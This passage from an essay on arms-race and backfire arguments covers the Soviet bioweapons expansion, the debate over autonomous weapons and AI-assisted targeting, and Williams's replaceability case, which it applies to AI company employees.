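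Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. That May Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak, said the KGB had acknowledged that military work caused it. He promised to shut the programme down, but the officers who ran it kept their jobs. Western aid helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, and outsiders could visit them. The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and talks on opening them collapsed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

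### Whether American restraint caused the expansion

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | | Starts a biological weapons programme |
| 1943 | Starts a programme | |
| August 1967 | | Secret decree orders preparations to match the American programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the programme | |
| November 1969 to mid-1971 | A double agent passes on false reports that the programme continues | Scientists begin to press for genetic engineering |
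| End of 1971 | | Central Committee approves a huge expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the American renunciation, but the programme was much older and had begun when no other country had one. In 1967, while the American programme was still running, Soviet leaders reviewed evidence of its success and ordered their own people to match it. The American programme had therefore provoked a Soviet response before the United States renounced the weapons.

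The 1967 decree did not achieve much. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed that the work was then so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas attributes its revival mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically skilled biochemist, and his ally General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal, but many former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov was the main person behind the revival. Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought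 nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

Nixon's decision could have helped either side of that dispute. Smirnov's opponents could cite the American judgment that the weapons were of little use. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying and had moved the work to companies and universities. The renunciation and the treaty also made a secret programme more tempting, because an enemy that believed nobody had such weapons would be slower to prepare for them. Zilinskas lists the hope of surprise among the Soviet motives, so American restraint may have contributed a little to the Soviet programme.

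Many Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement" (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He was about 19 when Nixon made the announcement and joined the Soviet programme years later, so his account is better evidence for what the programme's staff believed than for what Brezhnev believed in 1971. The KGB regularly briefed those staff on the supposed American programme.

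In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation inspecting former American biological weapons sites. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, they demanded to see a suspicious building and found a pile of grey powder, which a colonel tasted and identified as road salt. In Arkansas, another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower. The trip convinced Alibek that the Americans had ended their program, though not all his military colleagues agreed. He later decided that the most senior Soviet officials must have known this all along and kept up the story of an American program to motivate people like him. That is a guess, but it fits the fact that Soviet intelligence never found an American biological weapons site.

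American agencies had given the Soviets a reason for their suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they kept sending messages through a double agent, now claiming that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out early in 1971 and had stopped the deception by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

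Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. In later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The two statements are compatible, since false reports could have increased the anthrax work without causing the wider violation. The Central Committee papers that historians have seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about 1971.

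If the deception did matter, it weakens the backfire argument. The Soviets would have expanded their program because they thought America was still building weapons, and the remedy would have been to make American restraint easier to believe.

### Breaking an agreement and profiting from it

Much of the race-to-safety argument holds in this case. The Soviet Union went ahead with biological weapons after the United States stopped, was the more ruthless of the two, and was far in the lead by the 1980s. The remaining question is how much this lead benefited the Soviet Union.

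A rival that breaks an agreement may end up no better off than if it had complied. The side that held back is worse off for its restraint only if building the weapon would have protected it from some of the harm caused by the violation.

The Soviet Union gained little in peacetime. It could not use a secret weapon to deter or threaten anyone, and after signing the convention it could not reveal the weapon without admitting that it had broken the agreement. It put a lot of money and scarce scientific talent into the programme, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed its own citizens. The clearest beneficiaries were biologists who got laboratories and officers who kept their commands. Alibek recalls that in 1990 the head of the KGB was willing to trade the programme away, but the people who ran it refused to give it up.

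The Soviet programme might have been useful in a war. Its bombers could reach Europe and China, but no part of the United States except Alaska. *Biohazard* describes a 1988 meeting to plan for loading anthrax onto long-range missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. None of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had seen the war plans, but they suggested, from what military colleagues had told them, that the army might have used germs against the survivors of a nuclear war, against ports and airfields in a more limited war, or against China's enormous population. NATO countries were badly prepared for such attacks. The Soviet Union had therefore gained a wartime advantage, which wasn't necessarily worthless just because the war never came.

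But an American programme would have done little to reduce that advantage. Vaccines, masks, antibiotics and detectors protect people from germs, and Nixon's order allowed work on all of them. If NATO was unprepared, it needed a bigger defensive effort and better intelligence. The closure may have made intelligence worse, because some 2,200 American researchers and technicians lost their jobs, and people who no longer make a weapon may be slower to recognise one. That would have been a harm, though the government could have reduced it by keeping more of those people on defensive work.

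A supporter of the programme could also argue that the nuclear threat did not cover smaller attacks. No president would destroy Moscow over a suspicious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, so germs might have been a more proportionate reply. But America still had conventional weapons, chemical weapons and economic sanctions, and to reply with germs it would have had to be sure who had started the outbreak.

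Continuing the American programme would also have helped the Soviets. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 built on something already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Soviets learned about spreading germs through the air from books by Theodor Rosebury, an American weapons scientist, and apparently copied bomblets from reports the Pentagon had carelessly published. An active American programme would have given them more to copy and Smirnov a real threat to cite. It would also probably have prevented the convention, which was the basis for the Western demands of 1990.

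The convention did not stop poorer countries from trying to build biological weapons. Iraq signed it in 1972 and had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax by the Gulf War of 1991. An American stockpile would probably not have discouraged Iraq any more than American nuclear weapons did.

### Why holding back cost so little

America could tolerate Soviet cheating because it already had nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful and which the convention did not cover. A Soviet lead in biological weapons could not have brought a quick victory, because even if the Soviets had killed everyone in every American city, American submarines at sea could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. York's case for waiting on the hydrogen bomb also relied on an existing stockpile that waiting would not have reduced.

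The convention banned using biology to make weapons, but scientists could still make vaccines and study genes. Nobody had to give up a medicine or a profitable industry. America also kept some of its experts working on defensive research at Fort Detrick, so it could have restarted the weapons programme without beginning from nothing.

A pause in frontier AI would sacrifice more than the American renunciation did, because it would stop work on systems that companies sell and that might help cure diseases. No treaty could ban the dangerous systems as neatly as the convention banned weapons. A rival's lead might also grow quickly if AI systems did much of the research on their successors, and the side that had paused might have nothing comparable to the nuclear arsenal to respond with. The West did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until 17 years after the convention was signed, and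 it survived because the Soviets could not use their lead without risking their own destruction.

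## Autonomous weapons and the promise of fewer civilian deaths

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on. Their supporters say they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, so a ban would lead to more deaths. This applies the humane-weapon argument to AI itself. Haldane used that argument to defend gas, but he was concerned with the soldiers it hit, whereas this version is about civilians.

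The definition comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, which *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) quotes in full. It covers weapons that can attack without waiting for a person, including those that a person can override. It excludes drones that a pilot flies remotely and software that suggests targets for an officer to approve. A few weapons have met the definition for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which finds and shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The dispute is mainly about weapons that attack people.

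### Arkin's case

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, made the best-known case for these weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers commit crimes against civilians because they are frightened, angry, badly led or under more stress than people can bear.
2. A robot has no such feelings, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target.
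3. It may also have better sensors and combine information faster than a person can.
4. Robots could therefore, eventually, follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.
5. Fewer civilians would then die, so a ban imposed in advance would cost lives.

The first step is well supported. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew thought a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing.

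Machines can't panic, but they do make mistakes, and a fault in their software is present in every copy. Arkin lists the Patriot missile system among the autonomous weapons already in service. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the plane as an incoming missile.

Ganascia and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably recognise civilians. They argue that if people cannot tell from a photograph whether children are soldiers or are playing at war, a machine cannot learn to tell from the same photograph. Even the enormous improvements in AI since 2018 cannot supply information that the photograph doesn't contain. Arkin could reply that a robot can move closer and wait for a better picture, since it has no life to lose. That is probably his best argument, but it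 requires a commander who is willing to lose robots and time.

In his half of a 2015 debate, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, Arkin proposed limiting autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or finding snipers, in wars between states and not against insurgents. The weapons would work alongside soldiers, and people could override them. He described his research, which the US Army helped to fund, as "baby-steps", and had tested his prototype only in simulation. He supports a moratorium until researchers find out whether robots can do better than soldiers, and would accept a ban if they can't.

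So Arkin wants coordinated restraint too, for a limited time. He also thinks that these weapons are inevitable and that a ban would be unenforceable, and recalls that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. A moratorium would be no easier to enforce, and he admits that one is hard to imagine. Without a moratorium, armies could deploy the weapons without meeting any of his conditions.

### Russell on scale

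The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. He points out that the promise of fewer civilian deaths assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones. Far more civilians could die, even with accurate weapons, if more groups use them more often and for other purposes.

Russell expects this because a weapon that needs no operator can be small and cheap. A flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. In a scenario he calls speculative, a shipping container holds a million of them, and their owner releases them at once to kill every man of fighting age in a city. Better recognition would then help the attacker, because Arkin's improved sensors protect civilians only if the person who gives the orders wants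 to protect them.

Russell also says that armies would be content with a weapon that works 80% of the time, because they could send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.2% of the time. But an average of 0.6 weapons per target would still fail, and some of those may hit somebody else.

Autonomous weapons may already have begun to spread. According to a 2021 United Nations report, Turkish Kargu drones or similar weapons "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020 in Libya, which was under an arms embargo. The report doesn't make clear whether the weapons were choosing their own targets at the time.

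Critics also worry that nobody will be held responsible for the deaths. A soldier who shoots a child can stand trial, but if a robot does it, the commander can blame the manufacturer. Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. Other supporters say that the law on criminal intent and criminal negligence already covers whoever launches the attack. It does cover a commander who means to kill civilians, but negligence is harder to prove because a commander who used an approved weapon according to the manual has a good defence. Weak accountability also affects the number of deaths, since fear of punishment restrains some soldiers. Arkin hopes that robots could record violations by everyone on the battlefield, which would help if the army that owned the recordings released them.

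### Deaths per strike and the number of strikes

Armies have used fully autonomous weapons in only a few places so far, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). So the best evidence on how armies use greater accuracy comes from guided bombs, piloted drones and targeting software.

Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike. A weapon that halves the deaths per strike saves nobody if it also doubles the number of strikes. Arkin's argument is about deaths per strike. Like Gatling, who expected armies to send soldiers home, he has to assume that the improvement won't change how much fighting there is.

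Guided bombs kill fewer bystanders than unguided ones aimed at the same target. Arkin points out that Human Rights Watch, which now wants to ban autonomous weapons, called in 2003 for precision weapons to be used in cities. But the organisation also found that during that year's invasion of Iraq, all 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders missed them, and some killed dozens of civilians. The bombs were accurate, but they were aimed using faulty intelligence. Under a tenth of American bombs and missiles were guided in the 1991 Gulf War and about two-thirds in 2003, yet common estimates of civilians killed directly are about 3,500 for the first war and 7,400 for the 2003 invasion. Precision therefore didn't guarantee a lower total, though the figures don't show that it made things worse, because the wars were very different and in 2003 the Americans were fighting their way into Baghdad.

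Armed drones offer a closer comparison, because the United States used them in Pakistan under two presidents. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London compiled these figures from press reports and its own research:

| President | Strikes in Pakistan | Civilians reported killed | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004–09 | 51 | 167–332 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Obama, 2009–17 | 373 | 257–634 | 0.7–1.7 |

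Deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters or more, but the number of strikes rose sevenfold, so more civilians died in total. Part of the fall is due to one strike on a religious school in 2006, which killed about 80 people and raised the earlier average.

The American government reported far fewer civilian deaths. It said in 2016 that 473 strikes outside declared war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau's range for the same period was 380 to 801. Officials had secret intelligence that the Bureau lacked, but they also had an interest in a low number, and outsiders could not check how they decided who was a fighter.

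Even perfect figures would not show what would have happened without drones. The drones probably saved civilians if the alternative was a Pakistani ground offensive with artillery, but they added to civilian deaths if most of the targets would otherwise have been left alone. Both were probably true of some strikes. Because a drone strike carries little cost or risk for the attacker, it is more likely than a bomber strike or a raid to hit a target that would otherwise have been left alone.

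### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

A shortage of known targets used to limit air campaigns. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said his forces had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. Officers approve the strikes, so systems like this are not autonomous weapons.

Metagora's *File* (2023), a blog post, tabulates the number of targets Israel attacked in each Gaza war, using figures from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Dividing the usual estimates of Palestinian deaths by these numbers gives a rough measure of deaths per target, though the deaths counted include fighters and people killed by ground forces.

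| War | Targets per day | Palestinians killed | Killed per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 155 | about 1,400 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 187 | about 170 | 0.1 |
| 2014 | 103–122 | about 2,250 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 136 | about 260 | 0.2 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 429 | about 11,100 | 0.7 |

In 2021, when Israel was using the new targeting software, both numbers were fairly low. In 2023, after Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel, both were the highest of any of these wars. The software alone can't explain the difference. Israel's aims had changed, and its rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill had reportedly changed too. The software let Israel keep finding targets at the new pace.

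+972 also described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to GZERO Media, it marked 37,000 potential targets and was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. An opinion piece on the investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) said officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing a target. The army disputes this account, saying that the data was only advisory and that people made the decisions. It also told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists.

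If +972 is right, better identification would have saved relatively few people. Both +972 and Fortune (2024) reported that the army accepted 15 to 20 bystander deaths for each junior militant. Suppose a strike kills 15 bystanders. A 10% chance that the target is also a civilian raises the expected number of civilian deaths from 15 to 15.1, so a machine that identified targets perfectly would only lower it back to 15. A robot that obeyed its orders exactly would do no better, because the commander decides how many bystander deaths to accept.

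The civilian share of deaths in Gaza is disputed too. An Israeli military database named 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the total death toll was at least 53,000, according to Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%*. The 83% is the share of the dead not named in the database, so it overstates the civilian share if the army also killed fighters it could not name. Even if the army killed twice as many fighters as the database lists, about two-thirds of the dead were civilians. Nobody has shown how many of those civilians died in strikes that AI helped to plan.

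The United States has since used similar methods. American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

### Whether cleaner wars last longer

The legal historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Humane* (2021) that making war less brutal can make it easier to continue. In Moyn's account, American critics of the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 focused on torture, detention and civilian deaths. The government gave up some of the worst practices, and under Obama, drones and special forces took over much of the work of large armies. With fewer atrocities to protest, the public largely stopped asking whether the wars should go on. Moyn traces this worry to Tolstoy and to Nobel's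 friend Bertha von Suttner, who wanted to abolish war and distrusted attempts to make it gentler.

Arkin writes that peace is always better than war and that his argument applies only once human restraint has failed. But if Moyn is right, a weapon that makes war look cleaner can make that restraint more likely to fail. Discussing robot armies, Russell makes the related point that wars end when the death and destruction become intolerable to at least one side.

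The timing fits Moyn's argument, but the public's indifference has other explanations. The United States had no conscription, drones put no pilots at risk, and a broadly worded 2001 law let presidents attack new groups without another vote in Congress. Brutal wars can also last many years, as Syria's did. Moyn criticised the human rights lawyer Michael Ratner for helping to make the war on terror more acceptable, and Ratner's defenders replied that he had also gone to court to stop American wars.

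A long war can still kill fewer people than a shorter, more brutal one. All sides together directly killed about 46,000 Afghan civilians in the twenty years of war after 2001, while estimates for Vietnam run from several hundred thousand to two million. Moyn does not suggest making war crueller, and it would be hard to justify heavier bombing to an Afghan family on the grounds that American voters would lose patience sooner. Even if Moyn is wrong about humane conduct, autonomous weapons could prolong wars by sparing the attacker's soldiers, whose deaths voters tend to notice most.

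### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Any one of them can block a decision. The United States and Russia have long said a ban is unnecessary, and in 2021 the Americans proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. American military planners also fear falling behind China.

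At a drafting session in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a report, according to NV. The deleted passages required that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people check targets AI had identified. These requirements are close to Arkin's conditions. The Pentagon's directive contains similar safeguards, and Arkin called the 2012 version almost a moratorium. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the government had not published one by late September, Xinhua (2026) reported.

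On 21 November 2026 the member countries agreed to start developing international rules, with a target date of 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations, and most governments supported a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty campaigner's account of the last night. At about two in the morning the draft still called for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Less than two weeks later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was going ahead with a new command for autonomous weapons.

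A ban would be harder to check than the ban on gas, because soldiers may not be able to tell whether a person or a program aimed the drone that attacked them, and an army could add autonomy to an ordinary drone with new software.

Russell and others have discussed a narrower ban that avoids part of this problem. It would set a minimum weight and explosive charge, much as an 1868 declaration banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors can check the weight limit by weighing a drone. The ban would rule out the tiny weapons in Russell's container but allow larger ones, including many that might do what Arkin hopes. Russell thinks this ban would be better than nothing, but he dislikes it because it would permit machines to decide whom to kill and because manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons.

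For now, the ordinary laws of war apply. They forbid an army from using a weapon it cannot direct at soldiers rather than civilians, but they don't require the army to show that a robot would spare more civilians than a soldier would.

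## Refusing a job that someone worse will take

People who work on weapons can apply the backfire argument to a single job by saying that if they refuse it, the employer will hire someone worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known example for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In his story, someone worse really will take the job if it is refused, so the remaining question is whether that justifies taking it.

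### George's choice

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the job will exist whatever George does, and that if he refuses, it will go to a man of George's age who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. He admits that this man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George to have the post. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

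A utilitarian judges an action by its total effect on everybody's welfare. If George accepts, his family is better off and the research goes more slowly. The only obvious loser is the other candidate. By this standard George should clearly accept, but Williams thought that answer was wrong.

### Williams's objection

Williams traced the utilitarian answer to an idea he called negative responsibility, that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference who produces them. George must then count the other man's research against his own refusal, exactly as if it were his own. Williams objected that the other man has intentions of his own, and that George's refusal gives him an opportunity but doesn't make him do the research.

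His other objection concerned integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposition to chemical warfare may be one of George's. A utilitarian counts it as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase total satisfaction. Williams thought that a person who lived like this would be alienated from his own convictions. This objection doesn't depend on George's guilt, which Williams argued a consistent utilitarian should give almost no weight, because if accepting the job is right, feeling bad about it is irrational.

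Williams didn't think that refusing to take part is always right. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though not as readily as a utilitarian would. He didn't fully explain why the cases differ, but suggested it may matter that the villagers are standing in front of Jim, while George's victims are hypothetical. It may also matter that Jim has to act only once and the villagers are begging him to, whereas George would have to work on the weapons for years.

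Jonathan Glover took the utilitarian side, with reservations, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He compared Williams's view with a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admired people who live by this principle, but he thought that admiring someone's character easily leads us to believe he acted rightly, even when other people suffer because he kept his hands clean. He imagined Jim refusing to shoot and explaining that he had learned from an interesting article by Bernard Williams that he should keep his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. The joke is a little unfair, since Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

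Glover also doubted that moral feelings are a reliable guide. An atheist brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. George's revulsion could be a leftover of this kind, or it could be a sound judgement about weapons that kill people horribly. He can't tell which from the feeling alone.

### Small shares of a large harm

Glover did not think "if I don't do it, someone else will" was a good excuse in general. It would also excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody else can always be found to do their work. He distinguished this excuse from another, that one person's part is too small to matter.

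Whether a small contribution matters depends on the kind of threshold involved. An election has a sharp threshold, so a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect on the result. During an electricity shortage, by contrast, one heater might prolong a power cut by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but each further heater adds to the delay. Glover argued that in such cases each person is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so they return and each take a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again.

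So if George joins a team of 100 chemists, he can't claim that his hundredth of the weapon doesn't matter, but he can still say that his replacement would have contributed just as much.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they murdered him. Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, until the victims are in agony. He concluded that each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had inflicted all of one victim's pain himself.

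This answers chemists who work in the laboratory and say it would have finished the weapon without them. It doesn't settle what George should do, because both gunmen shoot, but only one person can take the job. Another of Parfit's examples is closer. Someone has tricked me into drinking a poison that will soon kill me painfully. You can save a third person's life, but only by a method that also kills me immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought you should do it, since I am no worse off and the third person lives. By the same reasoning, George may accept the job if doing so really reduces the harm.

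Taking the job isn't justified just because the harm would be the same if George refused. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen recounts a variation on Jim's story that Victor Tadros used to show this. The soldier intends to kill only one villager, and if Jim does it for him, Jim gets some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager dies either way, but it still seems plainly wrong for Jim to kill him. George's salary matters more than jellybeans because his children need it. Even so, the best argument for accepting the job is that he would do less harm than the other man.

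### How completely someone else replaces him

In real life, George would have to take the older chemist's word about the rival, and the older chemist is trying to recruit him. Replacement is also rarely as simple as one person taking another's place.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the simple version. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) objects that this leaves out the "Iteration Effect", in which the replacement gives up another job, a third person fills that job, and so on. This effect could defeat the older chemist's plan, because if the zealous candidate loses this post and joins another weapons laboratory, George has only changed where the candidate works.

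At the end of the chain, either somebody enters the field from outside or a post stays empty. Economists estimate how often each happens from supply and demand. When one willing worker refuses, employers have to raise pay slightly, which attracts some people but also leads employers to hire slightly fewer. Suppose a 1% rise in pay makes them hire d% fewer workers and attracts s% more applicants. Each refusal then shrinks the workforce by d ÷ (s + d) of a person. If d is 1, as it is for an employer with a fixed wage bill, and s is 3, the field loses a quarter of a worker per refusal. The older chemist assumes that d is zero, meaning the laboratory will fill the post whatever it costs.

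Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other man would do 100 units of weapons research a year and George, who is less keen, would do only 80. If George's refusal reduces the field's workforce by a tenth of a worker, the expected loss is 10 units, and 90 units get done without him.

| Part of a worker lost if George refuses | Research done if he refuses | Effect of accepting if George does 80 units | Effect of accepting if George does 50 units |
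|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 less | 50 less |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 less | 40 less |
| 0.3 | 70 | 10 more | 20 less |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 more | 10 more |

Taking the job slows the research only if the share of the work George would leave undone, compared with his replacement, is larger than the fraction of a worker the field would lose if he refused. If he does 80 units of work, that is 20% less than his replacement, so leaving aside the benefit to his family, he should refuse if the field would lose more than a fifth of a worker. If he does 50 units, the limit is half a worker.

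George's talent also matters. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retracted some of the careers charity's earlier emphasis on the idea. It said that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis. If the job is harmful, this is a reason to refuse it. If George is a better chemist than his rival and works diligently, he might produce 110 units, so accepting would speed up the research even if the laboratory could replace him completely. He would probably have to work badly on purpose to do less harm.

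### What the story leaves out

Glover thought the effects on other people were often the best reason to refuse. If colleagues respect George, he makes weapons research look more respectable by joining, while the zealot would change nobody's mind by joining. If George turns the job down on principle, he can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A candidate who fails to get the job will probably just complain about the shortage of posts.

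Williams had already considered the example George's refusal might set, and thought it made little difference because George is not a public figure and other people's views on chemical weapons are largely fixed. Glover accepted that few people's choices attract as much attention as Bertrand Russell's. Anyone who follows George's example can also be replaced. If each refusal reduces the field's workforce by a tenth of a worker, George would have to inspire nine others to refuse before the field lost the equivalent of one worker.

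But the fraction may rise as more people refuse. Glover called it a "spiral" when the number of people doing something influences how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. If good chemists start to avoid a laboratory, others may find it less attractive, and each further refusal becomes harder to make up for. Glover warned that it is very hard to know where a spiral will begin, so refusing in the hope of starting one is a gamble.

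The job may also change George. If he planned to work just hard enough to keep it, he would have to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubted that anyone could easily confine so much deception to one part of his life. George might come to despise himself, which would make it harder for him to act well in other ways.

George might also stop minding the work. MacAskill lists corruption by one's colleagues among the risks of taking a morally doubtful job for good reasons. After five years of friendships, promotions and interesting problems, George could be producing 100 units and still think of himself as the man who slows things down. Most of the physicists who joined the atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany stayed after that fear had gone; Rotblat, who resigned, was a rare exception. MacAskill suggests that people guard against such changes by declaring their intentions publicly,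 so that backing out would be embarrassing. George can't very well announce that he has come to work slowly. He could agree with a friend on the conditions under which he would leave, but only he would know whether they had been met.

### The case for accepting

Oskar Schindler is the best example of someone doing good inside a bad organisation. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and MacAskill points out that he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than somebody else would have. His case counts against the view that it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation, because that view implies he should have refused the job.

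But Schindler ran his factories and could see the people he was saving. A new chemist doesn't choose what the laboratory works on, though George might still be able to argue for work on vaccines and masks, report dangerous practices, or tell the public if the laboratory broke the law. Vladimir Pasechnik could reveal the scale of the Soviet germ programme in 1989 because he had directed one of its laboratories. But he had also spent years helping to build the programme, so his case doesn't show that joining one does more good than harm.

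MacAskill also has an answer to the argument from integrity. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. Few people would say that he betrayed his principles, because he was doing what he thought would best advance communism. If George's deepest commitment is that fewer people should die from chemical weapons, taking the job might be faithful to it. If he is committed to never making such weapons himself, taking the job would break that commitment, whoever would replace him. MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams was right about George. He also excludes jobs such as hit man and concentration camp guard from his argument.

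His strongest point is to ask what the people at risk would want if they knew all the facts. In Williams's story, they would surely want George in the laboratory rather than the zealot, so refusal is hard to defend if the facts are exactly as Williams describes them. In a real case, the people at risk would want to know how George could be sure about his rival, and whether George would still be working slowly in ten years.

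### Arms sales and AI companies

Governments use the same reasoning to defend arms sales. After police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "rather immaterial" because "They could buy CS gas from the US". Christensen replies that this argument holds only if the other seller would offer the same weapons at the same time, in the same quantity and at the same price. If Britain sells more cheaply, the buyer can spend what it saves on more weapons. In 2015 Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Without knowing how much it had allowed the company to sell, the government could hardly know that the sales made no difference.

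Christensen adds that arming an oppressive government can harm its victims by seeming to show contempt for them, even if it doesn't increase the number of weapons. That is true, but if an American company had supplied the gas, the protesters might have felt the same about America.

Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) reports that the Trump administration used the argument in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) also questions whether countries cut off from American weapons would quickly find other suppliers. An air force that flies American jets needs American spare parts and training, and changing suppliers can take years, though tear gas would be much easier to replace.

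People who work for AI companies face a similar choice. Scott Alexander argues against SURA, under which safety-minded employees would quit even if competitors carried on, partly because of who would be left to do the work. Anthropic has reasoned the same way about the companies that would replace it. Whether an employee should stay depends on the job as well as on the replacement. An engineer who makes models more capable is in much the same position as George, so being hard to replace is a reason to leave if the work is dangerous. For someone who makes models safer, being hard to replace is a reason to stay, unless the work mainly helps the company move faster.

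## Anthropic's decision not to promise a pause on its own, 2026

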